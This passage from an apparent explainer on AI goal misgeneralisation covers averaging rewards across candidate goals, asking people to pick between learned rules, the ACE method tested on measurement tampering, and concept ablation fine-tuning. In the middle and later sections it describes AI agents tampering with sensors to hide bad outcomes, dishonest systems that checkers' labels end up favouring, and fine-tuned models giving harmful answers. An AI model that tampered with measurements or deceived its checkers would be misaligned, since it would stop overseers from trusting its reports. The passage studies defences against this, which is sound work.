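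Averaging the rewards is not always prudent. Suppose a system is unsure whether it should create happy people or videos of happy people. It has 100 units of effort, and each unit produces either one happy person or ten videos. If it maximises the average of the two counts, it will make 1,000 videos and no happy people. If it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the counts, it will spend 50 units on each and produce 500 videos and 50 happy people. Using logarithms prevents the system from neglecting the goal that is harder to achieve, but half the effort still goes to unwanted videos.

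### When nobody can show the choice in a picture

The main objection to these methods is that nobody knows how to present the choice to a person when the concepts are abstract. In CoinRun, the person only has to compare two images. A more advanced system might have two versions of "liberty" or "helpfulness" that agreed in every earlier case, and neither might match any concept people have a word for. There may also be no single right version.

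One reply is that people don't have to understand the two rules, because they can judge particular cases. A system could describe situations in which the rules lead to different actions and ask people which action is better. This would often work, since people who can't define "dog" can still recognise that a poodle is one. But somebody has to describe the situations accurately and pick out what matters in them, and if the system does this, its wording could influence the answer.

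Designers could give the system the goal of finding out what people really want, so that it works out how to ask. Asking is meant to protect against a wrongly learned goal, but it does so only if the system has already correctly learned the goal of finding out what people want.

Judging cases can also favour the wrong rule. In the weather example of Friedl and colleagues, the honest and dishonest systems give different answers about the sunshine only when the checkers are wrong. If the same checkers label those disputed cases, every label will favour the dishonest system. A better source of labels, such as a sunshine recorder, would solve this, but it would mean using evidence other than the checkers' judgements.

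Sometimes the structure of a problem shows which rule is intended, so nobody has to choose. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on measurement tampering, in which an AI agent may interfere with sensors to hide a bad outcome. In the trusted training data the sensors are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" coincide. In the new data, about 10% of the positive readings are false. The agent has no reason to tamper when the outcome is good, so the two concepts can disagree only when the sensors report a good outcome and the actual outcome is bad. The head to keep is therefore the one that predicts "bad" when the two heads disagree.

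On one of the two tests, about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within about 0.01 of the best method's AUROC. On the other, which used generated stories, it did much better than two simple baselines but worse than the best method. The best method relied on contradictions between sensors, so it needed sensor readings from the untrusted data. ACE did not use those readings, so it could be useful against an agent that tampers without causing contradictions. Both tests used small language models, the larger with about a billion weights.

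### Removing an unwanted concept during training

If trainers can already name the concept they don't want, they may not need several candidate rules. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) find directions in a language model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and remove them while the model trains. The method requires no change to the training examples and no data from the new environment.

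Let h be the model's activations for an example, and let v be the unwanted direction, with length 1. At each step of fine-tuning, the method replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This sets the activity along v to zero, so later layers can't use it to fit the examples. In the earlier example with classes centred on (+1, +3) and (−1, −3), the second number was the shortcut, so v is (0, 1). Removing the activity along v moves the centres to (+1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the classifier has to rely on the intended feature.

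Casademunt and colleagues tried the method on three fine-tuning tasks. One was training on insecure code, which makes some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They report that the method reduced these answers about tenfold without reducing performance on the training task. The later study of a pre-existing persona subspace removed harmful directions throughout fine-tuning and found a similar effect.

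However, someone has to find the unwanted direction and recognise what it represents. A trainer who has never thought of chest drains as a shortcut won't look for a chest-drain direction. ACE could in principle reveal such a shortcut without anyone naming it first, but only if the unlabelled X-rays include collapsed lungs without drains.

Trainers can't use the training labels to find the shortcut's direction when the shortcut and the intended feature are perfectly correlated. The difference between the class averages contains both features, so removing it would move both class centres in the example to (0, 0), and the classifier would lose the intended feature along with the shortcut. Trainers need other data in which the two features vary separately, or interpretable directions that the model learned in pretraining.

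Even a correctly identified direction may also carry information about the intended concept. For example, removing what one of the mixed units in the skin lesion study represents could also remove information about the disease.
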